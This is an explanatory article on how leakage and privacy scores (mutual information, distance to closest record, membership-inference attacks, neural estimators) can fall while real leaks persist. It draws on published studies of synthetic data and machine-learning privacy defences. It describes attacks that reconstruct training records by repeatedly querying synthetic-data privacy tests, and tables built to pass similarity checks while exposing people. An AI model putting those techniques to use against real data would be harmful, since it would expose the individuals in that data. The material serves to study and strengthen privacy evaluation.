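# Goodhart's law in leakage testing: why a lower leakage score may not mean a smaller leak

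## Secrets, channels, leakage scores and release gates

Leakage testing checks how much a system reveals about information that should stay hidden. For instance, a hospital that publishes an artificial copy of its patient records needs to know whether a reader could work out who was in the real ones. Testers can rarely measure everything a reader could work out, so they measure a proxy, such as the success rate of one particular attack or the number of artificial records that match real ones. If the proxy is low enough, the hospital publishes. Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about monetary policy in the 1970s, holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it is meant to measure once people try to change it. In leakage testing, the score may therefore fall while the leak stays the same size.

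### The secret and the channel

The secret, S, is the information that should stay hidden, and the observable, Z, is everything a given observer can see of the system. S may be a cryptographic key, a diagnosis, or the fact that one person's record was in a dataset. Z may include the system's response time as well as its output. The channel is the way Z depends on S. Formally, it is a table of conditional probabilities P(z | s), with a row for each possible secret and a column for each possible observation. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) models programs with such a table. The channel exists whether or not anyone measures it, and the leak is what the observer can learn about S through it.

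If all the rows are identical, Z is independent of S and nothing leaks. Security researchers call this noninterference. It is often unattainable because useful systems have to reveal something. Smith gives the example of a password checker, which rules out one possible password each time it rejects a guess. An election has to publish its tally. So the practical question is how much leaks, and answering it requires a unit of measurement.

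One candidate is mutual information. Start with the entropy of the secret, H(S), which is the sum over all values s of P(s) · log₂(1/P(s)) and expresses the observer's initial uncertainty in bits. Then take H(S|Z), the average uncertainty that remains after the observer has seen Z. The mutual information is the difference:

I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

The other candidate is the guessing probability, the chance that the observer's best single guess at S is right after seeing Z. It equals the sum, over all observations z, of the largest value of P(z | s) · P(s) for any secret s. Smith calls this probability conditional vulnerability.

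Randomized response is a small example of both. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) dates the method to 1965. A survey asks a sensitive yes-or-no question, and the respondent flips a coin before answering. On heads, the respondent tells the truth. On tails, the respondent flips again and says yes or no according to the second flip. The answer is therefore true three quarters of the time, half the time because the respondent is honest and another quarter by luck. In the terms above, S is the true answer, Z is the spoken answer, and the channel flips one secret bit with probability 1/4.

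If yes and no are equally likely to be true, H(S) is 1 bit. Either answer the interviewer hears is true with probability 0.75, so the remaining uncertainty is 0.75 · log₂(4/3) + 0.25 · log₂(4), or about 0.81 bits. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.19 bits. The interviewer's best guess is always the answer they heard. The two possible answers each contribute 0.75 · 0.5 to the guessing probability, for a total of 0.75. Without hearing an answer, the interviewer would guess correctly with probability 0.5.

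Although these numbers describe the same channel, a fifth of a bit sounds negligible, while going from even odds to three in four does not, at least when the question was about a crime.

Differential privacy is a proven limit on how much any one record can change the distribution of a system's outputs. Its parameter ε, the privacy budget, sets that limit. Changing one record can make an output at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance for rare events. In the survey, each answer is three times as likely under one truth as under the other, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Cyffers shows how much the meaning of a given ε depends on the setting. If the respondent chooses among 3,790 emoji instead of two answers, randomized response at the same ε returns a wrong emoji 99.92% of the time. Returning the true one 75% of the time would require an ε of about 9.3.

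### Leakage scores and gates

The table has four entries for a one-bit secret and two possible answers, but for a language model that can write any paragraph, it has more columns than anyone could fill in. An observer may also be unable to extract everything the observable determines about the secret. Smith takes a worst-case view in which computing power doesn't limit the adversary, but real adversaries have limited computing power. Evaluators therefore use a leakage score, a measured stand-in for the leak. Four kinds of score come up repeatedly.

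Probe accuracy is the score to use when the observable is a large set of numbers, such as the internal values of a neural network. The tester trains a small classifier, called a probe, to recover the secret from those numbers, then measures how often it is right on fresh cases. A probe is one way of guessing, so its long-run accuracy cannot exceed the guessing probability, but it can be much lower. In the coin survey, a badly trained probe that ignores the spoken answer would be right half the time, even though the channel would leak as much as before.

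Attack success works similarly, except that the tester plays a specific adversary. In membership inference, the adversary tries to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) describes a strong version for synthetic data, which is artificial records produced by a generator trained on real ones. For each target record, the attacker trains 1,000 practice generators, half with the record and half without. The attacker then counts how many of each generator's synthetic rows match the target on random subsets of columns, and trains a classifier on those counts to predict whether a generator trained on the record. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the attack gives a higher rating to a dataset whose generator trained on the record than to one whose generator did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.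 *A Comprehensive Survey of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) also lists attribute inference, where the adversary knows part of a person's record and tries to fill in the rest.

Word match takes fewer resources. The tester searches the output for forbidden strings, such as names or passages from a confidential file, and counts the hits. For tables, the tester counts synthetic rows that are identical to real ones. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) warns that a match alone does not prove memorisation, because two different people may share the same values, and that an absence of matches does not establish privacy.

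A distance score measures how close a match is instead of requiring an exact one. Distance to closest record (DCR) is the distance between a synthetic record and the nearest real record, and a small distance suggests copying.

A gate passes or rejects a system according to whether its leakage score is below a threshold. Larger distances suggest less leakage, so a DCR gate sets a minimum instead. The DCR gate that Yao and colleagues examined is used in practice, including in commercial products. It measures the distance from each synthetic record to the training data and finds the 5th percentile, the distance that only the closest 5% of records fall below. It does the same for a holdout set of real records that the generator never saw. The synthetic data pass if their 5th percentile is at least as large as the holdout's. This test is reasonable because the holdout records are close to the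 training data only by coincidence, so synthetic records that are no closer are probably not copies.

Yao and colleagues ran three older generators, none of them tuned to pass the gate, on three datasets. In seven of the nine pairings every synthetic dataset passed, even under a stricter gate that added two closeness measures. Membership attacks on the datasets that passed still reached an AUC of 0.6 or more for a substantial share of the target records in most pairings, and 0.8 or more for some. The targets were 100 outliers per pairing, which favours the attacker, but when the researchers attacked every training record for one generator and one dataset, the AUC was still 0.6 or more for a fifth of the records. The attacks also did as well against datasets that passed as against those that failed, which undermines the gate as a test for leakage.

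### Optimisation pressure and Goodhart's law

Developers usually tune a system for its leakage score in some way. Optimisation pressure is how strongly they have trained, tuned or selected the system to lower that score. They may include the score in the training objective, so that every update to the model pushes the score down. They may build many candidates and keep the one with the lowest score. Or they may change the system each time it fails the release gate and test it again until it passes, which can look like ordinary debugging at the time.

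Selection alone can lower a leakage score considerably without reducing the leak. Suppose a team has twenty generators with identical leaks, and an attack has a 75% chance of succeeding on each attempt against any of them. The team tries the attack 100 times on each generator. The measured success rates vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about four percentage points, and the lowest of the twenty is around 67% on average. The team ships the generator with the lowest rate and reports an eight-point improvement, although it leaks as much as the other nineteen.

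Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, quote the law as the Bank of England economist Charles Goodhart put it in 1975: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The more familiar version is that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The older wording is more useful here because it is about a regularity, and Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, stresses that the regularity need not be spurious. It can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when the data was collected. Similarly, a finding that low attack success goes with small leaks depends on the systems used to test it, which may not have been tuned against the attack.

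Cyffers applies Goodhart's law to the privacy budget, ε. She compares ε to unemployment figures, which, once they became politically important, often fell because statisticians had stopped counting some of the unemployed. Researchers can similarly get a small ε by training a model first on public data and counting only the later training on private data against the budget. If some of the private records also appear in the public data, they influence the model during the first stage too. The mathematics of ε is still sound, but ε doesn't cover that stage.

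For Manheim and Garrabrant, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse, and they distinguish four variants:

- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect score also selects for the score's error, as with the luckiest of the twenty generators.
- Extremal: pressure drives the system to extreme scores, where the old relationship no longer holds, so that a generator tuned for enormous distances might shift every training row by one fixed amount that anyone who discovers it can undo.
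- Causal: the developer's own intervention breaks the link, as when deleting a list of names takes the name count to zero and leaves the job titles and dates that identify the same people.
- Adversarial: another party with different goals exploits the score, such as a supplier who learns which attack the buyer will run and hardens the product against that attack only.

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of how language-model evaluations fail, that applying any of these labels requires evidence of its mechanism, and that showing a proxy has diverged from its target requires measuring the target separately. They add that stronger optimisation can also improve the target. That seems right, since a developer who trains against a good attack may well end up with a smaller leak. In formal results reviewed in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), selection on a proxy can likewise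 stay useful or turn harmful, depending on how often the proxy's error takes extreme values.

### The inference under test

A release gate is based on the inference that a lower leakage score means a smaller leak. That inference depends on four premises. If one of them fails, the leak may still be small, but the score is no longer a good reason to think so.

1. The score measures the kind of leak that matters. Mutual information, for example, is an average, and *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that it suits a channel in repeated use better than an adversary who sees only one output.

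2. A low score rules out a large leak. An attack can fail because there is little to find or because the attack is weak. *CoRTeC* (2026), which presents a method for releasing synthetic tables, describes four membership attacks on 3,000 candidate records, along with a positive control, a case known to leak: 900 real training rows passed off as synthetic. The control checks whether the attacks can catch outright copying. It cannot check for subtler leaks, and the paper concedes that its attacks "bound leakage only as far as they are strong".

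3. Everything the observer sees is measured. A cryptographic device may produce flawless ciphertext while its running time or power consumption depends on the key. A test that reads only the ciphertext will give the device a clean score.

4. The link between score and leak survives the changes made to lower the score. Go back to the coin survey and suppose that the test consists of taking each answer at face value, which is right 75% of the time. The survey's publisher now swaps every yes and no in the released file. The same test is right 25% of the time, a drop of fifty points, while the mutual information is still 0.19 bits and anyone who learns of the swap can guess as well as before.

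## Whether the score measures the kind of leak that matters

Mutual information is an exact property of the channel, so it doesn't depend on the strength of an attack or the size of a sample. A gate based on it can still pass the more dangerous of two programs, as Smith showed with a pair of example programs.

Suppose the secret is a 64-bit number, such as a cryptographic key, and every value is equally likely. Program A prints the whole number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1. Program B always prints the last 9 bits.

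Program A prints all 64 bits one time in eight, which contributes 8 bits to the average. The rest of the time, the observer learns only that the number isn't divisible by 8. This gives log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits, and adds about 0.17 bits to the average. The mutual information is therefore about 8.2 bits for program A and exactly 9 bits for program B.

An adversary who gets one guess at the secret can read it from program A's output one time in eight. With program B, 55 bits are still unknown, so a guess succeeds about once in 2^55 attempts, or once in 36 quadrillion. A gate set at 8.5 bits passes program A and rejects program B.

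The average number of guesses that the adversary needs is no better a score. It is about 7 quintillion for program A and 18 quadrillion for program B, so program A looks almost 400 times safer. Program A's average is large because it includes the cases where the program reveals almost nothing, and an adversary who succeeds one time in eight may not care about those cases. *Source-level reasoning* (2024) cites program A as evidence that measures of this type could not show whether a leak was damaging.

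Smith instead bases the score on the guessing probability. He defines min-entropy as log₂ of one over that probability, and the leak as the drop in min-entropy when the adversary sees the output. For program A, min-entropy falls from 64 bits to about 3, a leak of about 61 bits. Program B's leak is still 9 bits, so the score now ranks the two programs correctly.

Smith's measure can also give the same score to leaks that pose different threats. Program C always prints all but the last three bits of the secret. One guess succeeds one time in eight, as with program A, so the measure assigns both programs a leak of about 61 bits. But an adversary allowed eight guesses will always break program C and will still usually fail against program A. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, program A may be worse, because its output shows the adversary when it is safe to guess. Smith acknowledges that a single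 number can hardly cover such different threats, but defends the measure on the grounds that the risk of a correct first guess is a basic concern in most of them.

A score taken from a single query also doesn't measure how much a program leaks over repeated queries. A password checker reveals whether a guess equals the secret, and a comparison program reveals whether the secret is larger than the guess. By Smith's measure, one query to either program leaks 1 bit. But after 64 well-chosen comparisons the adversary knows a 64-bit secret completely, while after 64 password attempts the chance of knowing it is only 65 in 2^64.

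A more flexible approach is to use a gain function, which assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every pairing of a guess with a true secret, according to what the guess is worth to the adversary. The tester then calculates the adversary's average gain under the best strategy. If a guess may list eight candidates and is worth 1 when the secret is among them, the average gain is 1 against program C and about 1/8 against program A. The main attraction, it seems to me, is that the tester has to decide what the adversary wants before calculating anything, whereas a team can easily adopt mutual information without discussing it.

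### Short messages and long-run rates

Averages over time can mislead, as averages over secrets can. A covert channel is a communication route that exists in a computer system contrary to its design. Security analysts traditionally scored these channels by capacity, the highest rate at which information can pass reliably over the long run. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, argue that capacity alone is not enough and describe a zero-capacity channel that transmits any message perfectly.

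Each use of their channel sends one bit without error. The first use takes 1 clock tick, the second 2, the third 4, and every later use takes twice as long as the one before. After n uses, the sender has transmitted n bits in 2^n − 1 ticks. The rate, n/(2^n − 1), approaches zero as n grows, so the capacity is zero. Yet the channel can send 4 bits in only 15 ticks. It can send a four-digit PIN, which takes 14 bits, in 16,383 ticks, or about 16 seconds if a tick is a millisecond.

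Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a small message criterion for use alongside capacity. The criterion covers the message's length in bits, the time it takes to send, and the fidelity with which it arrives. The system's owner decides which combinations are tolerable, and can tighten the limits for more sensitive secrets. Moskowitz and Kang offer no general thresholds, and probably could not, since the acceptable delay for a ten-bit message depends on what the ten bits are.

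The criterion also helps assess countermeasures. Moskowitz and Kang analyse a secure database in which a low-clearance user can update a record only if every higher-clearance user agrees. A malicious high-clearance user can send a 0 by agreeing and a 1 by refusing. Suppose 13 other users also vote, and the designers make each of them refuse at random 10% of the time. A 0 then gets through only about a quarter of the time, and the capacity falls from 1 bit per tick to about 0.15. As a result, honest users wait almost five ticks, on average, for an update.

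But the malicious user can repeat the same vote ten times. If the vote is to agree, there is about a 95% chance that at least one update succeeds, and a single success proves the message was 0. If the vote is to refuse, no update succeeds. So despite an 85% cut in capacity, the user can still send one bit in ten ticks with at most a 5% chance of error, and one bit is enough to disclose whether a patient has a particular disease.

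### Average and worst-case exposure

Scores that average over people have a similar weakness. Suppose a data release covers 10,000 patients and fully reveals a yes-or-no fact about ten of them but nothing about the other 9,990. An attack gets all ten right and roughly half of the rest, so its accuracy is about (10 + 4,995)/10,000, or 50.05%.

A different release might let the attacker guess each patient's answer correctly with a probability of 50.05%. The average accuracy is the same, but no patient loses much privacy. The tester could not distinguish either release from one with no leak, because chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about half a percentage point, ten times the 0.05-point effect.

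Replacing a crude proxy with an attack does not solve this problem if the tester averages the results. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025), a review by staff of the synthetic-data company Gretel, describes a grading scheme for membership attacks. Accuracy and precision are graded "Excellent" below 0.5 and "Poor" at 0.8 or above, and the overall grade is based on the average of many simulated attacks. An accuracy of 50.05% would only just miss the top grade, even with ten patients completely exposed.

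Two other summaries would reveal them. The tester can run the attack many times against each person and report how many people it identifies reliably, or measure the share of training records that the attack identifies without wrongly flagging any outsider. Both require more computation than a single average, which is one reason companies use distances instead.

### Distance to closest record against membership inference

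The usual DCR gate compares 5th percentiles, so it ignores how close the very closest records are. Yao and colleagues tested whether it still tracks the risk of membership inference. Their three older generators differ considerably in complexity. IndHist samples each column independently, BayNet learns which columns depend on which, and CTGAN trains a generator network against a second network that learns to detect synthetic records. The data came from the 1994 US census (the Adult dataset), a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign and the 2011 UK census.

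Only BayNet failed the test. On the UK census, 1.1% of its synthetic datasets failed on DCR alone, and 12% failed a stricter version that added two closeness measures. On the bank data, 0.4% failed the stricter version. Changing the threshold did not help on Adult, where every BayNet dataset passed at every percentile from 0 to 10, even though the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.8 for 54 of the 1,000 training records.

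The researchers then trained ten copies each of TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM, two diffusion models, a newer type of generator that turns random noise into records step by step. All twenty synthetic datasets passed the DCR gate. An attack using only the synthetic data picked out more than 5% of the training records in most datasets, and more than 10% in some, with no false alarms. An attack with access to the model's internals exceeded 20% on all ten TabDDPM datasets and on more than half of the ClavaDDPM ones. Each test used only 200 records from outside the training data, so the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%. Even so, the attacks clearly recovered information that the gate did not detect.

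The average distance was no more useful than the pass or fail result. If larger distances meant more privacy, distance and attack success should be negatively correlated. For the diffusion models, the correlations were 0.47, 0.11, 0.10 and −0.03, so three of the four were positive. Each correlation is based on ten datasets, and none is good evidence of any relationship.

One record shows how a large leak can leave the distance almost unchanged. Only one person in Adult has "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. The value appeared in the synthetic data 92% of the time when CTGAN trained on that person's record, and never when it trained without it. The membership attack reached an AUC of 0.94 for this person, yet every synthetic dataset passed the gate.

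Adult has 15 columns, and the distance adds up the differences across all of them with equal weight. Matching the rare country removes only one of those differences, and a synthetic row with that country can still differ from the real person in every other column, including age, job and education. Such rows were not the closest ones to the target. Using the 5th percentile weakens the effect further, because in a table of 1,000 rows it depends on roughly the fiftieth-closest row, regardless of what happens to one unusual row elsewhere.

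A search for the word "Holland" would have done slightly better than the attack, with an AUC of 0.96, but the tester would have had to know what to search for. Yao and colleagues argue that attacks that learn from examples have an advantage here, because a tester could add a check for unique values, but leaks can also come from combinations of ordinary ones. The word proves that somebody born in the Netherlands was in the training data, but the adversary can identify that person only by knowing enough to rule out the other candidates.

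### Tables that pass while exposing people

Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, examined twelve companies that sell synthetic data. All twelve used a similarity-based measure or filter, and five offered no differential privacy. The researchers then constructed tables that pass three common tests at once: the share of exact copies, DCR, and the ratio of the distances to the nearest and second-nearest real records.

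Their simplest example is a "synthetic" table that copies the holdout set exactly. Its distances to the training data equal those of the holdout set, so the table passes, even though publishing it would expose half of the company's sensitive data.

Another table contains every outlier in the training data, shifted by an imperceptible amount, plus identical filler rows, five times as many as there are training records. With 1,000 training records and 5,000 filler rows, the table could include about 260 near-copies without the 5th percentile falling on one of them. The statistic would then reflect only the filler, even though the table fully exposes the people most likely to be recognisable.

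These tables show that passing the tests puts no limit on the harm to any individual. Nobody would produce them by accident, so a defender of DCR could reasonably object that a test for honest developers need not withstand sabotage. But the Holland-Netherlands record is evidence that an ordinary generator can leak through the same gap without anyone intending it.

Some companies delete synthetic rows that are too close to real ones, but this filtering can even create a leak. Ganev and De Cristofaro simulated it with two-dimensional data, sampling 100,000 datasets from the true distribution and applying the filter. The deletions left holes around the training outliers, so anyone looking at the combined data could see where the outliers were. The effect does not carry over easily to tables with many columns unless the adversary targets specific records.

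The scores can also leak information about the training data. Many companies let customers generate synthetic data, edit it and run the privacy tests on the result. An adversary can use the tests to count a synthetic table's exact matches with the training data, then add a person's record and count again. If the number changes, that person was in the training data. This attack took two calls and less than a second, and achieved an AUC of 1.00 against all five generators tested. Three established membership attacks achieved between 0.51 and 0.95 on the same task.

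With more calls, the researchers reconstructed 78% to 100% of the training outliers. They submitted each candidate row alongside many copies of a common row whose distance they already knew, so they could use the overall score to calculate the candidate's distance. They then corrected the candidate one column at a time until it matched a real person's record. Training the generator with differential privacy did not stop the attack, because the tests still used the raw data. These attacks need repeated access to the scores, so they do not apply to a hospital that publishes one table and keeps its test results private.

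### The case for distance metrics

Distance metrics are popular for good reasons. Steier and colleagues point out that DCR is quantitative and easy to interpret, and that it targets an obvious danger, that a generator will output lightly altered copies of its training data. DCR also takes little compute. *ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026) reports a running time of under 0.2 seconds with a single trained generator. The strongest membership attack in its comparison required 1,200 training runs and additional data at least 19 times the size of the generator's training set.

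DCR does detect copied training rows, as it was designed to. When Scassola and colleagues released tables containing a known fraction of real training rows, the DCR score rose steadily with that fraction. A bad result is therefore a sound reason to stop a release, and the test takes almost no effort to run.

Good results are much less informative. The same researchers counted a risk as detected when a score exceeded chance in every repetition. DCR detected a risk in 3 of 33 combinations of dataset and generator. The strongest attack detected a risk in 19 of 21 when aimed at the most unusual record, but in only 9 of 21 when aimed at a typical record. The researchers work for Aindo, which sells a synthetic-data generator, and their paper promotes their own metric, which needs less computation. However, their comparison between DCR and the established attacks agrees with the independent results.

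Their scores for Adult suggest a more specific diagnosis. In this table 50 is chance level, and higher scores mean more leakage.

| Generator | DCR score | Attack on most unusual record | Attack on typical record |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BayNet | 76.4 | 82.8 | 82.0 |
| SynthPop | 56.6 | 79.0 | 66.9 |
| Aindo's own generator | 47.8 | 63.3 | 54.4 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 1,000 | 34.0 | 80.3 | 66.0 |
| ARF | 19.7 | 62.6 | 51.2 |
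| CTGAN | 12.5 | 59.2 | 54.2 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 0.7 | 51.1 | 50.4 |

DCR puts the seven generators in nearly the same order as the attack on the most unusual record, with a rank correlation of about 0.89. This result favours DCR and does not necessarily contradict Yao and colleagues, who compared records or repeated runs within one type of generator. Distance may give some indication of which generators copy more, at least on this dataset, even if it cannot identify the people at risk.

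The pass mark is a bigger problem. Five of the seven generators score below 50 on DCR, yet the attack still clearly beats chance against most of them. The ranking also contains one serious error. PrivBayes with ε = 1,000, a privacy budget so large that it guarantees very little, has a lower DCR score than Aindo's generator (34.0 against 47.8). A developer choosing between them by DCR score would pick PrivBayes, and the attack's score on the most unusual record would be 80.3 instead of 63.3.

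## What a failed attack shows about the leak

Membership attacks found people the distance metrics had missed, so a developer might replace the distance gate with an attack and release the system if the attack fails. A failed attack is reassuring only if it would have found a large leak.

### Guessers and lower bounds

For leaks measured in bits, an exact formula gives the amount that a poor attack misses. Suppose a tester builds a guesser, q, such as a probe. Given an observation z, the guesser assigns a probability q(s | z) to each possible secret s. Its log loss is log₂ of one over the probability it assigned to the true secret. The loss is 0 bits if that probability was 1, and 3 bits if it was 1/8.

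The ideal guesser uses the true probabilities, p(s | z). Its average log loss is H(S|Z), the uncertainty about S that remains after seeing Z. A guesser that uses any other probabilities, q(s | z), has a higher average loss. The excess is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D, which is the average of log₂(p(s | z)/q(s | z)).

D cannot be negative. The natural logarithm of x is never more than x − 1, so the average of ln(q/p) is at most the average of q/p, minus 1. Averaging q/p with the weights p simply adds up the guesser's probabilities, which total at most 1. The average of ln(q/p) is therefore zero or less, and D, which has the fraction the other way up, is zero or more. Subtracting the guesser's loss from H(S) then gives:

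H(S) − average log loss = I(S;Z) − D

The left side is a leakage score the tester can calculate. It never exceeds the mutual information, and equals it only if the guesser's probabilities are exactly right. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, credit the inequality to Barber and Agakov. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) derives the inequality from the same divergence.

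D is the part of the leak that the guesser missed. Calculating D requires the true probabilities, and a tester who knew them could measure the leak without a guesser.

The coin survey leaks 0.19 bits regardless of who is guessing, but a guesser can score less than that. A guesser that gives each answer a 75% chance of being true scores the full 0.19 bits, and one that ignores the answers scores 0. A guesser that gives each answer a 99% chance of being true has a best guess that is right just as often as the first guesser's, but it scores −0.67 bits because its score drops sharply whenever an answer is false.

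A developer can lower this score by shrinking the leak or by enlarging D. Swapping every yes and no in the survey file, as described earlier, lowers the first guesser's score from 0.19 to −0.60 bits entirely by enlarging D. When a developer trains a representation against a probe, a lower score could likewise come from either change.

### Neural estimates of mutual information

When the secret or the observable is too complicated for a guesser to assign probabilities, researchers often use a critic. A critic, T, is a function that gives a number to any pairing of a secret with an observation, preferably a high number for pairs that belong together. For any critic, the Donsker-Varadhan bound holds:

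I(S;Z) ≥ (average of T over true pairs) − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

A shuffled pair combines a secret with an observation drawn independently of it. The result is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Mutual information neural estimation, or MINE, trains a neural network as the critic to maximize the right-hand side.

*Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) gives a simple example of how the estimate can miss a leak. Let Z be an exact copy of an 8-bit secret, and let the critic output zero for every pair. Both terms of the estimate are then zero, so the estimate is zero, although the channel leaks all 8 bits. If the critic instead outputs 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the estimate is 1.4 bits. Raising the output for a match to 5 gives 6.6 bits, and raising it to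 10 gives almost 8.

Training would easily find a good critic for a channel this simple, but it may not for harder ones. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, tested several estimators on artificial data whose mutual information was known. When the true value was 106 nats, MINE gave about 35 and another method gave less than 5. When it was 4.1 nats, MINE gave 2.6. The test favoured the estimators, since McAllester and Stratos had used the true value to choose each one's settings.

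MINE can also overestimate the leak. The inequality holds for exact averages, but a tester has only a finite sample, and Poole and colleagues point out that the resulting estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The leak may therefore still be large when the reading is near zero, and a high reading is not quite proof of a leak.

Developers have nevertheless begun to train against such estimates. In *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) pass a question through two to five language models in turn, each with its own private context. Small two-layer critics learn to raise the estimate of how much each model's output reveals about its context. The language models learn to lower that estimate while still answering correctly. On medical and financial questions, the average estimate typically fell by 75% to 90%.

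They measured disclosure separately. On PrivacyLens, a benchmark of whether agents respect privacy norms, the estimate for a pair of small models fell from 0.64 to 0.12, while the leakage rate among helpful actions fell from 61% to 25%. The training evidently helped, but the estimate fell by four fifths and the leakage rate by only three fifths.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri call the estimate a "reliable proxy for leakage risk", citing correlations of −0.96 and −0.99 with the share of inference attempts that failed. These correlations are evidence about the adversary in the experiment, but a stronger one might use information that this adversary and the critic both missed. Under their theorem about pipelines, if each of five models leaks at most ε about its own context, the final output leaks at most 31ε about all five contexts together. The theorem can't rule out such an adversary here because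 it requires an upper limit on each model's leak, which MINE does not provide.

### What a sample can certify

Some difficulties would remain even with a better estimator. McAllester and Stratos consider any method that reports a lower bound on mutual information and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data. They prove that from N ≥ 50 samples, such a method will report no more than 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time. With a million samples, it will rarely report more than about 33 nats, or 47 bits. Even if a device printed its full 128-bit key, certifying the 128-bit leak this way would take more than 10^18 samples.

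A sample gives little information about values it does not contain. If all N values in a sample are different, they could have come from an unlimited supply or from a pool of a few times N² values. The entropy of the smaller pool is only about 2 ln N plus a constant, and a cautious method has to allow for that possibility.

A tester who plants the secrets can avoid this limit. If the tester generates the keys at random, H(S) is 128 bits by construction, and the tester only has to estimate the guesser's log loss. McAllester and Stratos show that ordinary sampling estimates this loss well as long as it cannot become too large. Suppose a guesser reads the key from the output but still assigns a small probability to every other key. By their formula, 10,000 trials of this guesser would certify about 125 bits of leakage.

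Planting secrets makes it easier to prove that a large leak exists, but a failed guess still does not prove that the leak is small.

### How many failures are enough

Even a good attack can miss a leak if the tester runs it too few times. A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting a leak of a given size when that leak exists.

Suppose an attack recovers a password with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance is 5% when pn is about 3, so if all n attempts fail, the tester can rule out a success rate above about 3/n at 95% confidence.

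Three hundred failures rule out a success rate above 1%. In a database of 10,000 patients, 1% is still 100 people. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the tester needs three million failures.

Rare but serious leaks are easy to miss. McAllester and Stratos note that an event with probability 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of not appearing in N samples, and the chance approaches 37% as N grows. If a program prints its key once in 10,000 runs on average, there is more than a one-in-three chance that it won't print the key in 10,000 test runs.

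An attacker guessing a yes-or-no secret is right half the time by luck, so the tester has to detect a small excess over 50%. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, detecting an accuracy of 55% takes about 600 independent trials, and detecting 51% takes about 15,000. For the release that fully exposed ten patients in 10,000, the attacker's average accuracy was 50.05%, and detecting the leak from that average would take about six million trials.

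Running more trials gives a more precise estimate of one attack's success rate under the test conditions. If a programming error makes the attack fail every time, three million failures will correctly show that this attack almost never works, but they won't show what a repaired version would find.

### Re-testing published defences

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* how much weak tests had overstated the protection that existing defences give against membership inference. They re-tested five training methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. Four were published privacy defences, and the fifth was self-supervised learning, which learns mainly from unlabelled images and which people often assume to be more private.

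The researchers started from LiRA, a leading membership attack. It trains many practice models, some with a target image and some without, then checks which group's confidence in the image is closer to the victim model's. Their score was the share of training images the attack identified while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of non-training images.

To see how far this share varies between images, they used 20,000 ordinary models, each trained on a random half of the data. The standard evaluation, which pools all the images, gave a score of 4%, but for the most vulnerable image the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time at the same false-alarm rate.

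Training 20,000 models for every defence is impractical, so the researchers used canaries, records planted in the training data to stand in for the most vulnerable ones. They trained 64 models per defence and put each of 500 canaries into a random half of them, which gave 32,000 guesses to score. The 500 most vulnerable real images would have been too weak a test, since they averaged 63% on ordinary models because few images are as exposed as the worst one. Images with random wrong labels came much closer to 99.9%, because a model that confidently calls a photograph of a frog a truck has probably trained on that mistake.

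The right canary depends on the defence. Wrong labels hardly affect a model that learns mostly without labels, so for self-supervised learning the researchers planted photographs from a different dataset. They also aimed the attack at the part of the model that had learned from the images. The attack then identified up to 65% of the canaries.

SELENA, another of the defences, trains several teacher models on overlapping parts of the data. A student model then learns about each image only from teachers that were not trained on it. SELENA's designers proved that the teachers reveal nothing about whether an image was in the training data when queried only about that image. But a teacher trained on a mislabelled image may give the student the same wrong label for a near-duplicate. The attack identified 13.8% of mislabelled canaries without a duplicate and 52.7% of those with a duplicate that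 might also be in the training data. Since the duplicate was present only half the time, the attack could not have done much better.

A third defence, HAMP, randomises the model's confidence scores but keeps the classes in the same order. LiRA, which depends on those scores, identified only 2.1% of ordinary training images. The researchers then switched to an attack that ignores confidence and records which of 18 shifted or mirrored copies of an image the model labels correctly. This nearly tripled the success rate before they introduced any canaries.

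Across the five methods, the new tests found from 2 to more than 50 times as much leakage as the pooled evaluation. They also changed the methods' ranking. One defence, which trains its final model only on synthetic images, had looked among the most private, but the attack identified 72.2% of its canaries, the second-worst result.

The factor of 50 reflects both the weakness of earlier attacks and the move from typical records to vulnerable ones. Aerni and colleagues argue that mislabelled images are not just an artificial worst case, because CIFAR-10 already contains mislabelled images and near-duplicates, and the 99.9% result came from a real image. Their experiments on only one dataset are enough to show that the earlier evaluations were unreliable, but not to predict the factor for other datasets.

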